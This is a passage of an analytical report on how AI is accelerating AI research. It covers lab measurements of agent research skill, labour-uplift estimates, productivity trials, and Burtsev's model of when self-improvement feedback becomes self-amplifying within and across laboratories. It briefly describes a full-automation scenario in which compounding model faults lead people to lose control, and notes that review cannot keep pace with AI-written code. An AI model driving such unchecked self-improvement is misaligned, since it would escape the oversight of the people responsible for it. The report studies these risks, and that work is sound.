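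Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in real research. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, drawn from Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

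The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic chose because people had gone wrong, so it does not show that the model is usually the better researcher. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the person's next step was strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In a session with equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model with those two rates would win about 42% of the comparisons. Skilled researchers presumably make more good choices than bad ones, which would lower the figure further.

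The second set of moments, included to check the judge, rules out a judge that always prefers Claude. But a judge that knows a detour ended badly may still be generous to any alternative. That bias should have helped the older models too, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone. With 129 moments, chance could shift each percentage by about eight points in either direction. The models have probably become better at choosing the next step, but how much better is uncertain.

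### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. By its definition, a research intern is a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

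OpenAI's definition of an intern includes the words "under human direction," so a system can meet it and still need someone to correct its course during a single day's work. Between January and July, OpenAI's agents generally became more successful at the tasks researchers gave them, at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of their recent successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

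Anthropic reports a higher success rate than OpenAI, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the companies define success differently. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Each company's trend is still informative. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if a Claude judge finds that Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. OpenAI includes tasks on which people had to step in, but leaves out those whose outcome its automatic classifier could not determine. Excluding unclear cases could inflate the agents' success rate, because research often goes wrong in ways that nobody can quickly confirm.

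OpenAI and Anthropic also compare how long agents and people work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had worked less in total than its people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI's ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, four agents might spend an afternoon trying the same repair in different ways, and three of the attempts might be useless.

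OpenAI's researchers are also changing the kinds of work they give to agents. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more in every category, with marked growth in technical help and monitoring of training runs. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure builders, so heavy use has spread well beyond a small group.

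The change has also affected hiring. Anthropic describes a typical career as starting with tasks specified by others, moving on to broader goals, and ending with decisions about which problems to work on. Claude is now strongest at the work that beginners used to do. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions now make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and that its hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement. Employees also spend time on what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents. If new staff acquire judgement mainly by doing beginners' tasks, laboratories may eventually have fewer people who can set the direction of research.

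### Three scenarios from Anthropic

Favaro and Clark describe three ways this division of labour could develop. In the first, progress stalls and models' current abilities spread through the economy. The stall might happen because more compute and data don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, they expect large changes, with companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. They consider this scenario unlikely because every ability they can measure has kept improving.

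In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. Each person steers more and more work, and the gains in efficiency compound. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark think the company is probably heading toward this scenario.

The third is full automation, in which computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods would set the pace and people would mostly oversee and verify the work. Rare faults in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as each generation built the next, until people lost control. Anthropic also considers it possible that the models would be good enough at research, and well enough aligned with human intentions, to find safety methods that people have missed.

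Whether the second scenario turns into the third depends largely on research judgement, the area with the least evidence. Favaro and Clark argue that progress could compound even if Claude never acquires good taste in problems. Great ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, they write, and most of the work in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the historical gain in efficiency came from two changes. One was the transformer, which counts against this argument. The other, a better division of compute between model size and data, came from long series of systematic training runs, which agents now do well. Models with poor taste might therefore find some of the big improvements and miss others.

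Outsiders have also questioned the company's motives. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, as saying that *When AI builds itself* contains "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Anthropic has a commercial reason to present Claude as a gifted researcher, but it also published the less flattering 20% result, the failure to transfer to larger models and a warning that counting lines of code overstates productivity. Its prediction of compounding gains is harder to accept on present evidence, because gains compound only if the time researchers save helps produce the next model. Favaro and Clark report that this is already becoming difficult because Claude now writes code faster than people at the company can review it.

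## Why faster researchers do not make a laboratory equally faster

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of a laboratory's researchers. Overall acceleration is the factor by which the laboratory's models improve faster than in an earlier reference period. A large labour uplift can produce a much smaller overall acceleration, because speeding up a task helps the laboratory only as much as that task was holding it back. Researchers still have to think, talk to colleagues and wait for experiments, and a new model needs chips as well as research.

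### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the basic limit in 1967, when engineers hoped to make computers faster by adding processors. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay the same, and the project takes 28 hours. It goes about 3.6 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the result for any such case:

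$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that speeds up, *s* is how many times faster it goes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole. If the 80 hours fell to zero, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than five times faster.

The slow part now takes 20 of the 28 hours. Doubling the speed of the fast part again would save 4 hours, while halving the slow part would save 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI research that separates these two routes. A more efficient AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that only people can do still limit the overall speedup. A more capable AI raises that limit by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

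A laboratory can speed up a good deal before its models can do research alone. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that the easiest gains come from shortening the time between having an idea and seeing whether it works. Agents already do much of the work in between, such as writing code and watching training runs. This work doesn't require good research taste, and a test of whether AI can complete whole projects would miss the benefit. But the law applies to this loop too. If a training run takes three days, faster coding and analysis still leave three days of waiting.

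Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. In practice they do more of whatever has become cheap. A researcher who used to spend an afternoon choosing the best of five designs might now have an agent build all five. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how well one kind of work can replace another. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more general formula in a 2026 note:

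$$S = \left[p\,s^{\sigma-1} + (1-p)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

If σ is 0, no kind of work can replace any other and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes *s* to the power *p*, and the project in the example goes 6.3 times faster. If σ is 2, the project goes 8.2 times faster. A tenfold speed-up of the same 80 hours can therefore make the project 3.6 or 8.2 times faster, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well.

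### Researchers and chips

Time saved on coding can go into other work, but it can't turn into chips. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The most common one is named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

$$R = L^{\alpha} E^{1-\alpha}$$

*R* is research output, *L* is labour, *E* is the compute available for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. If labour and compute matter equally, α is one half. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour then produces about 3.2 times as much research, and doubling research takes four times the labour. Adding labour can increase research output without limit, but each equal gain takes more labour than the last.

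With a strict bottleneck, output depends only on the scarcer input. A laboratory that already has enough people to keep its chips busy would gain nothing from more labour, however skilled. The table gives results for these two cases and two others, all four with equal weights and the same number of chips.

| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Research output with ten times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
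|---|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces compute fairly easily) | 4.3 times | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | No change | No change |

Better thinking can replace some computation, because a careful researcher chooses more informative experiments and runs them on smaller models. But each idea still needs testing, and the value of some ideas is clear only at scale. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so abundant labour would not bring an enormous speed-up.

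Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so if the two are easy to substitute, laboratories should have shifted their spending heavily towards compute. By this test they did. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which implies that labour easily replaces compute. But models also grew, and experiments had to grow with them to be informative about frontier models. Near-frontier experiments therefore became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero, which implies that compute is a strict bottleneck.

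Neither of Whitfill and Wu's results deserves much confidence. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no direct figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, an assumption they acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The definitions may differ, but that ratio is nine to one, while Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three.

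### Cotra's calculation

These formulas can also be used in reverse, to estimate the labour uplift needed to explain a laboratory's progress. Ajeya Cotra did this in November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), starting from the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

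The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. Doubling total progress then requires four units. If training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused are uncertain.

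In the second step, Cotra converts the speed-up in algorithmic progress into the increase in labour needed to produce it. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to perhaps 10, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

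An uplift of 10 is a larger gain than ten times the staff, because ten people rarely do ten times as much in an hour as one person. Cotra compares this uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The first step holds up well. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic progress is between three- and tenfold a year. At those rates, algorithms would have to improve about 2.6 to 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress, so Cotra's range is, if anything, slightly low.

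The starting figure is much less certain, and squaring it magnifies any error. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure is 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. If algorithms contribute between one and two times as much as compute, an acceleration of 1.4 requires a labour uplift of only about 3. The low end of METR's range requires an uplift of less than 1.5, and the high end requires 15 to 23.

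The weight on labour matters almost as much. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses about 70% for research in general, which is labour's share of research spending across the economy. Kwa cites the analyst Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the weight at 0.55.

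| Weight on labour | Basis | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Uplift needed for three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Salaries in AI development | 8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | Cotra's assumption | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's estimate | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | Research across the economy | 2.7 | 4.8 |

All four rows assume a Cobb-Douglas function. If labour replaced compute as poorly as in the third row of the earlier table, no labour uplift could make algorithms improve three times as fast. Anyone who accepts both a severe compute bottleneck and METR's doubling needs another explanation for the doubling. AI might also make better use of the chips, for example by preventing crashes or writing more efficient training code. Cotra's calculation attributes the whole gain to labour. If AI made the existing chips 1.5 times as useful for experiments, doubling algorithmic progress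 would need a labour uplift of about 2.7 instead of 4.

The adjustment for harder ideas has the opposite effect, and it may be too small. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so effort has to rise in proportion to efficiency to keep the pace steady. Three months at twice the normal pace would leave efficiency at about 1.3 times what it would otherwise have been, so the next improvements would take about 1.3 times the effort. With equal weights, that raises the required uplift from 4 to about 7. Three months at three times the normal pace raises it from 9 to 27. These figures depend heavily on how long the acceleration has lasted, and they grow as it continues.

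Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because reasonable changes to the assumptions produce answers from about 3 to more than 20.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa estimated labour uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and have become no faster at anything else, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that their total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

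This result hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved their time elsewhere, so they must write code very fast to produce eight times as much. With σ at 0.5, they would spend only 17% of their time on code and write it 23 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.75. With σ at 2, they would spend 83% of their time on code and write it less than five times as fast, for an uplift of 2.91. A strict bottleneck is impossible on these assumptions. Other work took half of researchers' time, so it could at most double, and they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code.

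The argument relies on researchers spending their time where it does the most good, but they may also write code because it has become easy or enjoyable. The extra code might be worth little, like a polished display of a project's structure that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa guesses that such code could be 5% to 20% as valuable as their usual code.

AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of about 1.8 would leave a 4.4-fold rise, for which Kwa's more detailed model, which separates important from unimportant code, gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of the output left after adjusting for length were worthless, real output would have risen 2.7-fold and the simple formula would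 give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa still thinks the uplift is likely above 2, with a central estimate of 2.5, but says others at METR disagree.

Kwa's model also provides a check on Cotra's. With eight times as much code and equal weights, a tenfold uplift would require researchers to become 12.5 times as productive at everything apart from coding, including thinking, planning and talking to colleagues. If code output had doubled again by October, to 16 times the old level, they would still need to be more than six times as productive at everything else. That is hard to believe, since Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering, with less in research judgement. With 16 times the code output and a 50% productivity gain in other work, the uplift would be about 5, which is still large but easier to reconcile with how researchers spend their time.

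### Trials and surveys

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people AI, withhold it from others and compare the results. METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), used 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and the true figure was probably between 2% and 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

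The result applies to the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. It reported in February 2026 that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

By then the method was failing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said that they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low. Agents also made time hard to record, because developers worked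 on something else while an agent ran. If a developer spent ten minutes on a task and the agent spent three hours, either figure could reasonably be recorded as the time the task took.

Surveys avoid these problems by relying on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked 3 times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value diverge because people take on new tasks when those tasks become quicker to do. If an agent takes an hour to build a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand, the worker can truthfully report a speed-up of 20, but the gain in value is small if the chart was barely worth an hour's work.

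People are also poor judges of how long work would have taken without AI. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. Survey respondents later estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial was finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. The groups and questions were different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could see public work from only two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

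The sample may also have favoured enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. The uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff now report is also their own estimate. It would be more useful if we knew whether they mean speed or value, and what their managers would say.

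### The cost of checking

Faster researchers produce more ideas and code for the laboratory to check. Checking often means training models and comparing them, so part of the compute bottleneck is a bottleneck in checking.

The effort that goes into self-improvement is easier to measure in small agents. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, ran agents through 194 programming and computer-administration tasks, using two language models. The models' weights stayed fixed, but most of the agents could improve their notes, skills or control software between tasks. The researchers recorded how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) went into doing the tasks, proposing improvements and checking them.

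In three of the more elaborate improvement methods, checking took 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tokens used for self-improvement. It took about 50% to 60% of all tokens, including those used to do the tasks. On one set of 89 tasks, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, compared with 182 million to do the tasks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a smaller but more extreme example, a run in which agents used about 15,000 tokens to work out an improvement and 45 million to evaluate it. A model that could invent improvements without using any tokens would have saved about 0.03% of the total. Amdahl's law applies to cost as it does to time. If everything except checking had been free in the three methods that Zhang and colleagues measured, self-improvement would have been only 1.07 to 1.34 times cheaper.

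Some of that checking was wasteful. Zhang and colleagues also tried a much simpler agent that kept a short note of lessons from its failures and did not test changes to the note. It was at least as accurate as the three elaborate methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Each comparison came from a single run, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The simple agent also had a reliable automatic test of whether each task had succeeded, which is rare in research.

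Without an outside signal like that, skipping the checks can stop progress altogether. In a survey of self-improving systems, Wen found that improvement was strongest where checking was most reliable, as with computer-checked proofs, and weakest where models relied on their own confidence. In one experiment Wen describes, models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the changes shrank by 55% as the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress.

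## When the feedback becomes self-amplifying, in one laboratory or across several

Limits on chips, checking and human judgement reduce how much of each AI improvement reaches the next model. The remaining gains can still compound if they raise research productivity faster than research gets harder. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, turned this comparison into a formula in the August 2026 paper *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev's model treats a laboratory's people as part of the system, so the laboratory's feedback can become self-amplifying before AI does all the work.

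### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev measures a research system's capability, *x*, by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so each unit increase in *x* cuts that cost by the same percentage. Four quantities describe the feedback.

| Quantity | Meaning | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive gain, *a* | How much a rise in AI capability could raise later research productivity if nothing held it back | Models that improve at research itself, and not only at tasks such as recalling rare facts |
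| Operational closure, χ | The fraction of that possible gain that survives testing, integration, training and deployment | Faster review, or more chips for experiments |
| Frontier hardening, σ | The rate at which further progress becomes more difficult as capability rises | Using up the easy ideas |
| Feedback delay, τ | The time between an improvement in AI and its return as greater research productivity | Longer training runs or slower tests |

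Operational closure differs from autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory where people review every change, provided they review quickly and well, and low in one where agents work alone but most of their results fail the tests. It can also fall as output grows, which may be happening at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

Suppose a laboratory's capability rises by an unexpected 0.01 on Burtsev's scale. If *a* is 3 and χ is 0.5, feedback raises later research productivity by 3 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1.5%. If σ is 2, the same rise makes further progress 2% harder. The laboratory loses more than it gains, so its lead over the path it would otherwise have followed shrinks. The reproduction number is the ratio of the two effects:

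$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

In this example *R* is 0.75. If the laboratory improved its testing until χ reached 0.8, *R* would be 1.2, and a small extra gain would grow from one development cycle to the next. (The paper's conclusion prints the formula as χ/*a*σ, which is a misprint.)

Burtsev derives the ratio from an equation for the pace of progress:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,f(x)\,e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}$$

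The baseline *r* depends on staff, chips and money. The function *f* shrinks as ideas become harder to find, and σ is the proportional rate at which it shrinks. Φ adds up the feedback from the capability the laboratory had a time τ ago, and its slope is χ*a*. If *v* is the current pace, a small extra gain ξ changes as follows:

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = v\left[\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau) - \sigma\,\xi(t)\right]$$

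The feedback term increases the gain and the hardening term reduces it. The gain grows only if χ*a* is larger than σ, that is, when *R* > 1.

### Speed and delay

The pace *v* multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect which is larger. A laboratory that doubled its baseline by buying chips and hiring people would progress twice as fast with the same *R*. Fast progress therefore does not prove self-amplification. A laboratory could also pass *R* = 1 while progressing slowly, and nobody would notice for some time.

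Speed and feedback are harder to separate in real laboratories. Burtsev acknowledges that more compute can also raise operational closure, strengthen the research gain or shorten the development cycle. For example, new chips might let a laboratory test ideas it used to discard, which would raise χ. But a steep rise in benchmark scores doesn't show whether a laboratory is spending more or its gains are producing further gains.

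The delay limits how fast amplification can go. If an extra gain grows at a steady rate λ, the gain that is feeding back today is smaller than the present one by a factor of *e*<sup>−λτ</sup>. For growth to continue, feedback from that smaller, older gain has to outweigh hardening from the present one, so χ*a* *e*<sup>−λτ</sup> must be larger than σ. Rearranging gives the limit:

$$\lambda < \frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

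With *R* at 1.2 and a delay of six months, an extra gain needs at least 1.9 years to double, however many people and chips the laboratory has. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that time. The delay also varies within a laboratory. Researchers can start using a better harness within days, while a better pretraining method has to wait for a run that takes weeks or months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) extends the point to runaway growth. In some mathematical models, capability becomes infinite by a definite date, called a singularity. This can't happen if every trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of trips would fit in before that date, and each would add a finite amount. The trips would have to keep getting shorter. If the first took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, an infinite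 number would fit into four years. Training AI models and building chip factories presumably take some minimum time, so a real explosion would not reach a singularity.

Even with a fixed delay, growth can be enormous. If each trip around the feedback loop adds the square of the current capability, a system that starts at 10 reaches 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before any singularity, but they say nobody knows where the bend begins for AI research.

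### How amplification can start and stop

In Burtsev's worked example, *x* = 0 is present capability and *x* = 1 is the limit of the current research paradigm, meaning what today's general approach to AI could ever achieve. Operational closure rises as models improve, and hardening increases without limit as *x* approaches 1:

$$\chi(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{\beta}{1-x}$$

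The constant *k* sets how sharply closure rises, and β sets how quickly research gets harder. With *a* = 3, *k* = 10 and β = 2, the formulas give these values:

| Capability, *x* | Operational closure, χ | Frontier hardening, σ | Reproduction number, *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

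Amplification starts at about *x* = 0.11, because the laboratory has become better at turning AI's contributions into new models. It stops at about 0.30, because closure has almost reached its maximum while research keeps getting harder.

An observer would probably miss the whole period of self-amplification, because progress would look steady. Ignoring the delay, the pace of progress rises by only about 2% between those two points, which are four to five years apart. Without feedback, the pace would have fallen by 38% over the same range.

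Burtsev ran the model with several values of *a* and a six-month delay in every run, marking artificial general intelligence (AGI) at *x* = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at *x* = 0.8. AGI here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and ASI means performing far better on the same tasks. The peak values of *R* in the table follow from the formulas above.

| Recursive gain, *a* | Peak *R* | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
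|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 5.28 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These dates follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the values of *a* to produce different kinds of behaviour. The positions of AGI and ASI are also illustrative.

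The pattern is more useful than the dates. Feedback can matter even when *R* stays below 1, because gains that shrink in each cycle still add up. With *a* at 0.5, *R* never gets near 1, but ASI arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. Stronger feedback also shortens the time between AGI and ASI much more than the time before AGI, so two forecasters could differ by a few years about when AGI arrives and by decades about how long ASI takes after that.

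Amplification can begin again if a new type of network or training method moves the limit outwards, which would lower σ and raise *R* immediately. A shortage of computing power could reduce what a laboratory can deploy. In Burtsev's scenario, ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and the effective supply grows by about 28% a year. If the laboratory has only twice the compute that AGI needs when its software reaches that level, it runs short before ASI. That growth rate looks pessimistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

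### Several laboratories

Two laboratories that could not amplify their own gains may be able to do so together. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7 within itself and also receives 0.5 from the other. If one makes an extra gain of size 1, it keeps 0.7 of it in the next cycle, and the other gets 0.5. In the cycle after that, each builds on both amounts:

| Cycle | Laboratory A alone | A with transfer | B with transfer | Total with transfer |
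|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.07 |

By the fourth cycle, each laboratory has more than the original gain. Burtsev collects these numbers in a reproduction matrix:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row shows how much one laboratory receives from itself and from the other. The network's reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the combined gains eventually multiply each cycle. Here it is 0.7 + 0.5, or 1.2.

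Transfer has to go both ways for this to work. If the laboratories receive *p* and *q* from each other, the network's number is 0.7 plus the square root of *p* × *q*. With 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, it is 0.92 and the gains fade. If B learns from A but A learns nothing from B, the network's number stays at 0.7. Two laboratories need transfers of more than 0.3 each to amplify together, while with five, each would need only slightly more than 0.075 from each of the others. The size of the transfers therefore gives a less arbitrary basis for choosing whether to treat the laboratory or the field as the thing that improves.

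Burtsev compares three invented networks of competitors. "Effort" is research effort relative to the single-laboratory scenario with *a* = 3.

| Network | Starting conditions | Effort | Delay in years | Years to first AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Leader at exactly 1, others below; weak transfer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | All below 1; strong transfer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 2.82 |
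| Global competition | All below 1; uneven transfer, network at about 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The open network goes from AGI to ASI fastest despite having the least research effort and a longer delay than the closed one. Strong transfer can evidently make up for both disadvantages in the model, but Burtsev chose how strong to make it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether real openness would speed up AI development more than secrecy does.

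Openness would also change who benefits. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. That danger is greatest when a laboratory keeps its gains to itself. Sharing them would keep competitors closer together, but it could also push the whole field above 1 even if no laboratory would have got there alone.

Real laboratories share gains through several channels, and the evidence of how much they share is indirect. Published papers were once an important channel, as when Google's competitors adopted the transformer, but companies now withhold more. When METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its knowledge would help competitors and hasn't fully reached them. But it also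 has a commercial interest in secrecy, and its belief doesn't show how much the knowledge would help.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, let other developers build on a finished model without repeating its training. They spread the original developer's methods less completely, because the weights don't include a description of how that developer produced them.

Employees who change companies take their knowledge of methods with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. At that rate, at least half of a company's employees at any time have been there for less than a year. Many must have brought useful knowledge, but the estimates don't show how many came from competitors or how much faster their new employers progressed as a result.

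Gains may spread between laboratories fastest through shared tools. Weco AI used models from Anthropic and Google to improve its research agent, so a better model from either company could have helped Weco as soon as it was on sale. But the best models often aren't on sale. According to a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI companies have stronger internal models than the public can use. Customers therefore receive some of the gain late. Theft could spread gains sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a very advanced model, and perhaps its weights.

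These observations make some transfer almost certain, but they can't establish whether the figure between two laboratories is 0.5 or 0.05. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how much a gain at one laboratory raised research productivity at another. One clue is Lorica's report that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. If gains spread quickly and completely, those figures should be closer together.

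### The economists' condition

Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar threshold from economics. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute, and call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three terms:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

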